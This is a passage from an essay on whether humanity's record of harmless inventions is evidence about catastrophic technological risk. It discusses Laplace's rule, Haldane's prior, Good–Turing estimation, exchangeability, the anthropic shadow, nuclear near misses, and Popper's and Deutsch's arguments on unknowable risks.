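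In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad repeated Laplace's calculation for an urn with a fixed number of balls, drawn without replacement. He found the same rule for the next ball, however many balls the urn holds. He also found that, after n harmless draws, the chance that all N balls in the urn are harmless is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For 1,000 draws from an urn of a million balls, this is only about 0.1 per cent.

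On these figures the vulnerable world hypothesis, in its loose form, would be 99.9 per cent certain, but this result depends mostly on the assumptions. Broad treated every number of black balls from zero to a million as equally likely, so the credence in zero started at one in 1,000,001. The 1,000 harmless draws multiplied it by about 1,000, which raised it only to about one in 1,000.

The mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys saw this as a serious fault in Laplace's approach. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* that the approach implied no general rule could become highly probable until someone had sampled nearly the whole class. Tabarrok's condition that someone must empty the urn would then apply to high confidence as well as to proof. But this requirement follows from Laplace's prior, and other priors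 do not imply it.

### How far the answer depends on the prior

Replacing Laplace's prior with others that favour smaller shares of black balls illustrates this. Statisticians often use a family of curves called beta distributions for this purpose. In a Beta(a,1) prior, the credence that the share of black balls is below p is pᵃ. Setting a = 1 gives Laplace's prior, and smaller values of a put more credence on very small shares. After 1,000 harmless draws, the chance that the next 1,000 are also harmless is close to (1/2)ᵃ.

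| Value of a | Prior credence that fewer than one ball in a million is black | Risk on the next draw | Risk over the next 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.001% | 0.7% |

Every row has the same record, but the risk over the next 1,000 draws varies about seventyfold. Someone who starts with a = 0.01 is fairly sure that black balls are extremely rare, and 1,000 harmless draws give them no reason to change their mind.

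Winkler and colleagues show that "noninformative" priors, which are designed to have little influence on the result, can fail to do this when the event has never happened. Several priors have a claim to be noninformative, and after ten trials without an event, their upper 95 per cent bounds on its probability range from nearly zero to 24 per cent. All of the symmetrical ones also imply a 50 per cent initial chance that most inventions destroy civilization, which few people would accept as a starting assumption.

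They prefer a prior based on what people already know. In their example, radiologists know that an old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the new agent's risk, twelve times the risk of the old one. If the radiologists instead start by expecting the new agent to resemble the old one, and are 95 per cent sure that its risk is less than five times as high, their estimate after the 167 patients is 0.022 per cent. For undiscovered technologies, there is no known rate of disaster on which to base such a prior.

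All the beta priors in the table also give zero probability to a share of exactly zero. Anyone who uses one assumes from the start that black balls exist, and no number of harmless draws can change that. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this problem by reserving part of the prior for the possibility that there are no exceptions. Wagenmakers and colleagues set out the simplest case, which gives half the credence to "no exceptions" and spreads the other half evenly over all possible shares, as Laplace did.

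After n harmless draws, the credence that there are no black balls rises from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 draws, it is 99.9 per cent. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the credence in Laplace's view, on which the next 1,000 draws have a 50 per cent chance of including a black ball. The overall risk for those draws is about 0.05 per cent, a thousand times lower than Laplace's figure. The risk on the next draw alone is about one in a million.

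This result seems to support the optimist because Haldane compares an urn with no black balls to one in which, on average, half the balls are black. A long run of harmless inventions is strong evidence against the second urn, but a pessimist would more plausibly expect black balls to be rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues give general formulas that cover this view. The table below applies them, again starting with a credence of 50 per cent that black balls exist.

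| Expected share of black balls, if there are any | Credence that they exist after 1,000 harmless draws | Risk over the next 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| About 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 11% |
| About 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.98% | 0.05% |

The first and last rows have the same risk for different reasons. In the first row, the record almost rules out black balls. In the last row, it provides almost no evidence about whether they exist, but any that do are so rare that another 1,000 draws will probably miss them.

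The table bears on Bostrom's view that nobody should be at all confident his hypothesis is false. Someone who starts with Haldane's prior could be very confident after 1,000 draws that at least the loose version is false. Someone who expects one ball in a million to be black could not, but should also expect a long wait for a black ball. Anyone who thinks both that the hypothesis is quite likely and that the danger is near has to expect something like the middle row, or have a reason to think that future inventions will be riskier than past ones.

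Haldane's figure also depends on how historians count inventions. If they split each of the 1,000 into ten smaller ones, the record becomes 10,000 harmless draws, and the estimated risk over an equally long future falls from 0.05 to 0.005 per cent, though the history is the same. Laplace's figure stays at 50 per cent because it depends only on the length of the future relative to the past.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

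The calculations so far sort balls only by whether they are black. Another branch of statistics deals with samples in which new kinds of thing may appear. Its best-known result is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). Good credited the central formula to Alan Turing, who had suggested it to him several years earlier.

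Suppose a zoologist catches N animals at random, and n₁ species appear exactly once in the sample. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then about n₁/N. If 40 species appear once among 1,000 animals, the chance is about 4 per cent. To see why, the zoologist can set aside each animal in turn and check whether its species appears among the other 999. For 40 of the 1,000 animals it does not, so about 4 per cent of the animals would have belonged to a new species if they had been caught last.

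The method can reveal a lot about things nobody has observed. Efron and Thisted (1976) applied this kind of reasoning to Shakespeare's works, which contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them used only once. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in the works, but showed that the data could not set an upper limit.

Good and Toulmin (1956) worked out how to estimate the number of new species a zoologist would find by enlarging a sample, but their estimate becomes unreliable if the additional sample is larger than the original. A forecast of all future technology would probably have to go far beyond that limit.

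The estimator measures novelty rather than harm, which is the main difficulty in applying it to black balls. It can indicate that Shakespeare knew thousands of words he never wrote down, but not whether any of them were insults. Likewise, if historians sorted 1,000 inventions into kinds and found 200 kinds with a single member, they could estimate a 20 per cent chance that the next invention would be of a new kind, but not how many new kinds are dangerous. If a black ball would have to be of a new kind, 20 per cent is an upper limit on the risk, but the rule of three already gives a much lower limit of 0.3 per cent.

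The result also depends on how the inventions are classified. If the historians count every invention as its own kind, all 1,000 kinds appear once, and the estimated chance that the next invention will be a new kind is 100%. If they recognize only two kinds, harmless and black, no kind appears exactly once (n₁ = 0), and the estimated chance of a black ball is zero. Zoologists have a fairly settled idea of what a species is, but there is no agreed way to divide inventions into kinds. Good warned that his results apply better the larger n₁ is, so the estimate of zero should not be trusted.

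### Are future inventions like past ones?

A long run of harmless inventions is evidence about future inventions only if they resemble past ones in the relevant way. The record may also mislead because an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to report it. But even an outside observer, who would have survived, would need to know whether future inventions resemble past ones.

Probability theorists express the required resemblance as exchangeability. Draws are exchangeable for a person who gives any set of results the same probability regardless of order. For example, the person must think that a black ball followed by two harmless ones is as likely as two harmless ones followed by a black ball. The draws need not be independent. When someone draws from an urn without putting balls back, each draw changes the chances for the next, but all orders of the same results are still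 equally likely.

The logician W. E. Johnson introduced this assumption in 1924. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone who regards past and future draws as exchangeable must, after a long enough record, expect future frequencies to be close to past ones. Zabell explains that this answers the old question of whether nature is like an urn. It is like one to the extent that people judge its events exchangeable. De Finetti's result does not establish that anyone should make that judgment, and two people who both make it may still reach different estimates because they began with different priors.

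It is hard to defend treating inventions as exchangeable draws. Suppose that historians in the distant future list the first 2,000 inventions in order and find that exactly one was a black ball. If the draws are exchangeable, there is a 50 per cent chance that it was among the first 1,000, and pottery is as likely to be the black ball as the latest method of altering a virus. Most people would guess that it came late, since early inventors could not release much energy or alter living things very precisely. Someone who thinks so would have expected the first 1,000 inventions to be harmless anyway, and so learns less from the fact that they were.

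Bostrom thinks the risk of accidental devastation is negligible for most inventions, but could be significant for one that disturbs nature in a new way or creates conditions without historical precedent. By definition, the record of past inventions contains no cases of those conditions.

The risk per draw can rise steadily for a long time without producing a black ball. Suppose the risk doubles every 100 draws, and the first 1,000 draws together had a 5 per cent chance of including a black ball, so that a clean record was likely. The next 100 draws would carry about as much risk as all the previous 1,000, and civilization would have roughly a 95 per cent chance of surviving them. Draws 1,001 to 2,000 together would carry about 1,000 times as much risk as the first 1,000, and survival would be practically impossible.

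Exchangeability could also fail in the other direction. If wealth, medicine and earlier protective inventions make each new technology safer, an estimate based on the record will be too high. If the risk halved every 100 draws, the next 1,000 draws would carry about a thousandth of the risk of the first 1,000. A record without disasters is to be expected under either trend, so it gives almost no help in determining whether the risk is rising or falling.

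An analyst can try to avoid the problem by counting only past inventions that more closely resemble the new one. An invention that lets people alter viruses has more in common with earlier biotechnology than with the plough. But this leaves fewer cases. If 50 of the 1,000 past inventions are similar enough to count, the upper 95 per cent bound on the chance of a black ball rises from 0.3 to about 6 per cent per draw, and if only ten are, it rises to 26 per cent.

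The choice of class is partly a judgment about what makes a technology dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger comes from concentrated energy will group nuclear weapons with dynamite, while someone who worries about things that copy themselves will group engineered viruses with computer worms. They will get different bounds for the same new device, and we can't tell from the count of harmless inventions which class is right. If a technology is the first of its kind, its class is empty, and Laplace's rule gives a risk of one half, which is its starting prior.

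## Does our own survival count as evidence?

If a black ball killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone alive therefore looks back on a history without such a ball, however dangerous the urn is. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers.

Suppose humanity has made 1,000 draws from one of two urns. In the safer urn, each draw has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing everyone, and in the more dangerous one the chance is 1 per cent. A Martian astronomer who saw all 1,000 draws turn out harmless would strongly favour the safer urn. Such a run has about a 90 per cent chance with the safer urn and a 0.004 per cent chance with the dangerous one, so the odds should shift in the safer urn's favour by a factor of about 21,000.

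People on Earth might argue that they cannot reason this way. Given that they are alive to look, they were certain to find a clean record:

P(clean record | safer urn, observers exist) = P(clean record | dangerous urn, observers exist) = 1

By Bayes' theorem, an observation that is equally likely under every hypothesis does not change the probability of any of them. On this view, a run of harmless inventions is no evidence about the risk of extinction.

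### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie argued against this kind of reasoning with a story about a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could shrug this off, reasoning that he wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. Leslie thought this response was plainly inadequate, because the prisoner has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

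If each marksman misses one time in ten when trying to kill, the chance that all fifty miss is 10⁻⁵⁰. A prisoner who survives should therefore be practically certain that they missed on purpose, even if he had put the chance of such a plot at one in a million.

The calculation that gave a likelihood of 1 assumed survival, and once survival is assumed, the clean record adds nothing. But the prisoner's survival is itself evidence, because it was far more likely if the marksmen meant to miss. People on Earth can likewise ask how likely it was that anyone would still be here after 1,000 draws, and they get the same answers as the Martian, 90 per cent and 0.004 per cent.

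Toby Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates the disagreement with a choice between two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger, survives and has to play again. If survival carries no information, the player has no reason to prefer either gun and would switch for a trivial reward. A player who treats survival as evidence would keep the same gun.

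Before the first round, a player who plans to keep the gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds. A player who plans to switch has to use the dangerous gun once, so their chance is about 1 in 1,000. Crisford accepts that this does not prove which probabilities are correct, but it is a strong practical reason to count survival as evidence.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that selection effects make natural catastrophes look rarer than they are. Geologists estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt from craters, ash and other traces. But nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth within the last million years, because after such an impact nobody would be here to look. The "anthropic shadow" is the range of past catastrophes that people could not have observed for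 this reason.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in some past period. P is the probability that it happens, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it does. Given that people exist today, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

"Anthropic Shadow" uses the example of an eruption like that of Toba, in Indonesia, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000 some 74,000 years ago. It sets the probability of such an eruption at P = 0.5 and the probability that humanity survives one at Q = 0.1. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, 45 have a fatal one and 5 have one that people survive. Survivors therefore find an eruption in only 5 of 55 histories, or 1 in 11. The true probability is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

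This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and a black ball that causes extinction has Q = 0. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that people should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The shadow could also matter indirectly for new inventions. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) reasons that if the shadow is real, people are more likely to live in a world where a natural catastrophe is long overdue and an unexpectedly small human action could set it off. An apparently mild technology might then be a black ball because the planet is already close to catastrophe.

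### Why the two effects cancel

The figure of 5.5 is the correct number of eruptions to expect in the survivors' past when P is known. But geologists are trying to estimate P, and they start from a rough count of past eruptions.

Crisford compares this with a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. After a million years the sky is still blue. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than the true rate would suggest, so the inhabitants might raise their estimate of the rate. But a blue sky is also more likely on a planet where catastrophes are rare, which is a reason to lower the estimate. The two corrections cancel exactly, so the inhabitants don't need to adjust their estimate because the sky is blue.

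The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes the same case in more detail. If there were k eruptions in n periods and people survived them all, the probability of that history is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The factor Qᵏ does not depend on P, so it does not affect which values of P the evidence favours. The rest is the standard formula for k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. If geologists find one eruption in 11 periods, the best-supported value of P is 1/11, without any correction. If every eruption is fatal, survivors find none, and the probability of their history is (1 − P)ⁿ, the expression behind the rule of three.

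Thomas attributes the original argument to base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when reading a test result without considering how common the disease is. One can infer from the survivors' record that the true rate is higher than the observed one only by ignoring that survival was already evidence of a very low rate.

Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened to Earth. They have the same geological records and both know that Jack exists. They differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack should agree with Jill.

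Crisford sets out two assumptions under which the anthropic shadow can still exist. The first is that there are a great many inhabited planets, and the second is that people should think of themselves as random members of a group that includes only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. With enough planets, some observers will reach that stage however high the risk is, so their existence is not evidence of safety.

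"The same stage" is hard to define. It could be measured by the age of the planet, the time since life began or the time since someone first used language. Widening the group of observers brings in the "doomsday argument", which holds that humanity's future is probably short because otherwise people alive today would be unusually early. Crisford also considers the self-indication assumption, a rival rule that favours hypotheses with more observers, and finds no anthropic shadow under that rule either.

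Thomas acknowledges that philosophers still dispute how to match credences to known chances when the number of people is uncertain. But nothing in the 2010 model justifies ignoring the evidence from our survival, and the special assumptions that might justify it are hard to defend.

If the critics are right, survival is exactly as strong a piece of evidence as the harmless draws that made it possible. It also bears on Bostrom's remark that humanity has "just been lucky", because survival counts more heavily against a view of the past the more luck that view requires. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that past inventions carried a total extinction risk of 90 per cent or of 10 per cent. Survival should reduce their credence in the higher figure from 50 to 10 per cent.

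### Devastation leaves witnesses

The dispute matters much less for the vulnerable world hypothesis as Bostrom defines it. His threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a long economic collapse, and either would leave billions of people alive. In Ćirković and colleagues' model, if P is 0.5 and humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the event, the ratio of 5.5 falls to 1.0005.

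Some selection effect remains when an event kills only part of the population, since fewer people are alive to look back on it. Ember Reed gives a formula for this effect in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* (2022). If a share X of all worlds suffers the event, and the average population is A in those worlds and B in the others, the share of people with the event in their past is AX / (AX + B(1 − X)).

The table below applies the formula to a case where half of all worlds suffer the event. For the sake of argument, it assumes that each person should reason as if chosen at random from everyone now alive in all these worlds, an assumption that favours the shadow.

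| Share of the population killed | Chance that a living person finds no such event in the past |
|---|---|
| None (economic collapse only) | 50% |
| 15% | 54% |
| 95% | 95% |
| Everyone | 100% |

In a perfectly safe world, the chance of finding no such event is always 100 per cent. At Bostrom's threshold, a clean record is therefore still nearly twice as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, and the selection effect barely weakens the evidence. By this reasoning, the record is almost useless as evidence at 95 per cent mortality and useless at extinction.

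So the fact that no invention has devastated civilization is largely ordinary evidence, whatever one thinks of the anthropic shadow. The shadow applies fully only to the hypothesis that an invention could cause extinction. Even there, smaller disasters might offer some guidance. Ćirković and colleagues consider extrapolating from smaller asteroid impacts, which leave observers alive, to the largest ones, though they doubt that anyone knows where to start. Extrapolation would be even harder for inventions, because no known pattern connects the number of moderately destructive technologies with the number that could kill everyone.

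### What the age of the Earth shows

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence free of selection effects, in case the Earth's survival could not count as evidence. They began with objects whose destruction would not have harmed anyone on Earth. The other planets, from Mercury to Neptune, have lasted 4.6 billion years without collapsing into black holes or lumps of strange matter. If one had collapsed, astronomers would still detect the pull of its mass but could see that it had changed.

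Observing other planets doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it destroy another planet before it arrived here. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If such catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to produce a planet that late, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. With one catastrophe every billion years on average, a region would be less than 2 per cent as likely to last 9 billion years as to last 5 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with an estimate of when habitable planets formed. They ruled out an average interval between sterilizing catastrophes shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence,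 and one shorter than 1.1 billion years at 99.9 per cent.

Thomas considers the argument from the Earth's formation date unnecessary. If survival counts as evidence, the fact that no vacuum decay has reached this region in 13.7 billion years rules out intervals shorter than about 4.5 billion years at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is a stronger bound than the formation date gives.

Neither bound covers new inventions. Both assume a catastrophe rate that is roughly constant and does not depend on human activity. The Earth would have formed at the same time whether or not a laboratory could one day make a virus that kills everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude nuclear war, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology. Their result extends to human experiments only where nature already does the same thing more often, as physicists have argued is the case for particle colliders.

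The long history of *Homo sapiens* has the same limitation, because nearly all of it passed before anyone could split an atom or edit a gene. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who used the species' survival for about 200,000 years to put an upper limit on natural extinction risk. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000.

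### What nature has not tried

According to a related argument, if some simple physical process could destroy the world, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen considers this argument in the case of Ice-9, a fictional form of ice from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more Ice-9. The Earth still has oceans after billions of years, so perhaps no such substance is possible.

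Nielsen finds this reasonable in some respects, but thinks it overlooks how little a random search covers compared with a directed one. Suppose a dangerous crystal needs 100 molecules in a particular arrangement, and each molecule can take one of ten positions. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Even if every molecule in the oceans had joined a new arrangement every trillionth of a second since the Earth formed, fewer than 10⁷⁶ arrangements would have occurred, which is less than one in a trillion trillion.

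Nuclear weapons are an example of how people can design things that natural processes are very unlikely to produce by chance. Uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, sustained a slow chain reaction about two billion years ago, but geologists have found no trace of a natural nuclear explosion on Earth. Physicists set off a nuclear explosion in 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission. A bomb requires concentrated fissile material to come together extremely fast, and geological processes do not create these conditions.

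Survival is therefore good evidence against dangers that nature has had many chances to trigger, but weak evidence against those that appear only when somebody purifies, assembles or designs something. The inhabitants of Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand could have pointed to billions of years without a fire before the first spark ignited the sand.

### Nuclear near misses

Near misses offer some information about catastrophes that have not happened. Several things usually have to go wrong before a nuclear war starts, and historians can study cases where some of them did.

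Reed describes four such cases. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed in North Carolina, and both bombs were partly armed when they left the aircraft. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov opposed men on his Soviet submarine who wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. In 1980 a dropped wrench led to an explosion that threw a nine-megaton warhead out of its silo in Arkansas. In 1995 Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate against what turned out to be a scientific rocket.

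For the sake of argument, Reed gives each incident a 50 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, so the chance of escaping all four is 6.25 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of escaping all four would be 81 per cent. By ordinary reasoning, the absence of war favours the lower estimate by 13 to 1. Reed resists this conclusion by supposing that many worlds exist and that most people live in those that escaped war. That argument depends on the same disputed assumptions as the anthropic shadow, and on Reed's estimate that a nuclear war would kill 95 per cent of humanity. If fewer people died, the selection effect would be smaller.

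Bostrom cites experts who disagree about how likely nuclear war has been. In 2013, Lundgren used a set of near misses to estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought, in hindsight, that the Cuban missile crisis alone had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability has always been very low.

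The peaceful outcome of one crisis is weak evidence of how likely war was. Someone who thought a 40 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of war over Cuba equally likely should still give the higher figure a 38 per cent probability after learning that no war followed. The whole period since the first Soviet test in 1949 is more informative, but by the rule of three it is still consistent with an annual risk of up to 3.9 per cent. If the true risk was 1 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war was 46 per cent.

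Near misses add something to that count because they show how often the early steps towards war occur. A history with several serious alarms is more worrying than one with none. But nobody has seen the last step, from alarm to nuclear war, and estimates of its probability come mostly from judgments about what Arkhipov, Yeltsin and others might have done. These incidents also involved weapons that only a few governments could build. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, far more people could have decided to use nuclear weapons.

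## Can a probability be given to a danger nobody has thought of?

Historians can ask how close a crisis came to nuclear war because they know what a nuclear war is and roughly which steps lead to one, but nobody can list the steps towards a danger that nobody has imagined. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch make the strongest case that probability does not apply to such a danger. Their argument is about how knowledge grows, so it cannot be answered with more data about past inventions.

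### Popper's argument

Popper put the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to know where history is heading. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes it in full. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
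2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper called the second step decisive. He defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. He also gave a longer proof, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing. In it, he argued that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before doing the work that produces them.

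Popper ruled out forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome. Economists, for example, may still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. But undiscovered technologies are the clearest case of such influence.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an article from a libertarian economics institute, objects that the second step is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later but do not know now, so nobody can have any of it now. This doesn't show that nobody can predict what people will later accept as knowledge, or that there will be any surprises. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students they will fail some exam questions because nobody can know the answers they don't know. Students would fail any such questions, but that doesn't show that the exam contains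 any.

According to the article, it is still a good bet that unexpected discoveries will change history. It also notes that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. The television example is relevant to black balls because the vulnerable world hypothesis is about what inventions do. Someone who has no idea how to build a cheap device that destroys cities can still ask whether one will someday do so.

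### Deutsch's extension to probabilities

Someone who uses credences could accept everything Popper wrote and still assign probabilities to unknown dangers, just as a card player who cannot predict the next card can still give each card a probability. Deutsch rejects this reasoning. In a sentence from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted in the blog post *The Unknowable Future*, he denies that any good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect events.

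Deutsch explained his reasons in Joe Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*. He thinks frequencies are a guide to probabilities only where people have a good explanation of the physical process that produces them. Card players have such an explanation, because they know what is in the pack and what shuffling does to it. Astronomers have one for the asteroid belt, so they can calculate the chance that an object from it will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but he thinks they cannot do this for objects from the distant Oort cloud or other parts of the galaxy. Nobody knows the full set of possible inventions or the process that determines which ones are made.

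His main example is a forecaster in 1900 who tries to predict how people will produce energy. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could provide it. If someone had revealed that nuclear power was coming, the forecaster might have concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. That would also have been wrong, because the forecaster could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power. Adding one missing idea to a forecast is not enough when that idea's effect depends on other ideas that are still missing.

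Deutsch thinks rational action is still possible. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of the same book, he discusses President Kennedy's plan to send people to the Moon. Success depended on solving problems that nobody had yet met, which made the probabilities "profoundly unknowable". But people could argue that no law of physics forbade it and that the rest was a matter of finding out how. Deutsch thinks this argument was reason enough to try, even without a probability.

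He also rejects the urn. He told Walker that each white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones, because fundamental knowledge protects against dangers that nobody yet knows about. He argued that people should draw faster, because past civilizations could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming or irrigation, and none destroyed itself by creating too much scientific knowledge.

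This is close to Tabarrok's argument about antidotes, and it fits badly with Deutsch's principle. The number of black balls that a discovery removes or adds depends on what people learn later, so if nobody can assign a probability to the harm, nobody can assign one to the protection either. Deutsch could answer that he is explaining why knowledge protects people, not making a forecast. But he can recommend drawing faster only if he expects more protection than danger, and that is a judgment about what is likely.

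### Expecting a surprise without knowing what it is

The forecaster in 1900 could not have put nuclear power on the list, but could have added "a source that nobody now knows about". The recent history of steam and electricity gave some reason to expect one. The forecaster could have given this entry a probability of 20 per cent without the contradiction Popper described, because doing so required no knowledge of what the source would be.

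The Good–Turing estimator gives a probability that the next observation will be of an unseen species. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) develops a formal theory of beliefs about the unseen. It describes a series of observations by which ones match, without naming what they are. After four observations, for example, the record might be that the third matched the first, while the second and fourth matched nothing. A person can then have a credence that the fifth will match none of them, even without a name for what it would be.

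So a credence about a future discovery may be justified even if nobody can predict the discovery's content. This matters less for black balls, because a record of how often new things have appeared is little guide to whether the next ones will be harmful. The Good–Turing estimator has the same limitation. The forecaster's 20 per cent covered both safe and dangerous sources of energy, and the history of steam would not have helped to divide it between them.

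Some defenders of credences argue that anyone can be made to reveal one. For example, a woman could choose between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if an invention that nobody has yet conceived kills a million people before 2100, and the second if she draws a red ball from an urn of 1,000. Red balls are then added until she prefers the draw. If she switches at 50, her credence is about 5 per cent. Her neighbour might switch at a single red ball, and neither could show the other to be mistaken. The bets show that she can choose when she has to, but they do not answer Deutsch's complaint that no explanation supports either number.

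But his boundary between the calculable and the unknowable is less sharp than it looks. He accepts that even a prediction of Mars's orbit assumes that nobody will learn how to move the planet and choose to do so. The same applies to his asteroids, because within a thousand years people may learn to deflect one or steer one towards the Earth. Astronomers can calculate how often asteroids will be on course to hit the Earth, but whether one does hit depends partly on new knowledge.

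Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued against Masrani that predicting the climate and predicting the dangers of advanced AI differ only in degree. Masrani replied that climate forecasts use universal physical laws, while forecasts about AI extend trends that could stop at any time. But physical laws determine only how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide warms the planet. How much people emit in 2080 will depend partly on inventions that do not exist yet. Daniel therefore seems right that the difference is one of degree, but it is very large, because a climate forecaster understands most of the process, while someone assessing a technology nobody has thought of has to guess nearly all of it.

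### "You never know"

The philosopher Robert Crease objects instead to how people use such guesses. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) responds to a newspaper article by Peter Reynosa, a poet and painter, who feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might destroy the world. Reynosa was vague about how, and appealed to "unknown unknowns". Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, had made the phrase famous in 2002, when a reporter asked him for evidence that Iraq might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. Crease argues that both men treated a lack of evidence as a reason to act as if they had some. Anyone could use the same argument against mobile phones or vaccines.

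Physicists had calculated a probability above zero that the collider would produce something dangerous, but Crease does not count this as even slight evidence of a threat. He distinguishes "established" probabilities, such as those of coin tosses and human mortality, from "fictive" ones. Established probabilities come from sound principles and observed frequencies. Fictive ones rest on assumed principles and starting conditions, with no data from similar cases, and Crease thinks it would be folly to act on them. He adds that someone could surely invent a theory that gives poetry and painting a non-zero chance of driving people to mass murder, and that this would be no reason to ban poets.

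The best reply uses the record of surprises in subjects that experts thought they understood. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, gives several examples. Physicists expected a laser of about 1 megajoule to achieve fusion ignition, the point at which a reaction gives out more energy than the laser puts in. The National Ignition Facility in California built one of about 2 megajoules and for years failed to achieve ignition, partly because imperfections in the fuel capsules mattered more than anyone had expected. Some safety calculations for nuclear reactors gave one failure per million years of operation. The world's reactors have had more than one serious accident in a total of about 15,000 years of operation, although at the calculated rate the chance of even one was about 1.5 per cent.

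These cases are evidence of how often experts overlook something important. Someone who widens a margin of error because of them is using data, so Crease's charge does not apply. But the cases cannot justify what Reynosa wanted. Closing the collider could have unforeseen consequences, as could running it, and Crease maintains that investigating the world is far safer than leaving it uninvestigated. To single out one machine, a critic needs a reason to think its surprises would be worse than those of other machines, and giving that reason would mean describing the danger at least in part.

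### Measuring surprise in physics

Hatfield, an astrophysicist at Oxford, also tried to calculate how much wider the margins should be. He uses "unknown unknown" to mean anything that researchers left out of their model and did not otherwise anticipate. This definition is broader than a possibility nobody has conceived, since it includes known effects that turn out much larger than expected. He tested two existing methods for combining independent measurements of the same quantity.

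The first method, which William Press published in 1996, treats each measurement as either right or worthless. The analyst does not have to know φ, the probability that a measurement in this field is right, because the calculation estimates it from how well the measurements agree. If a measurement is worthless, the analyst relies on the prior. The second method, by Bernal and colleagues (2018), treats every measurement as informative but allows that each may be off by an unknown amount and that its stated margin of error may be too narrow.

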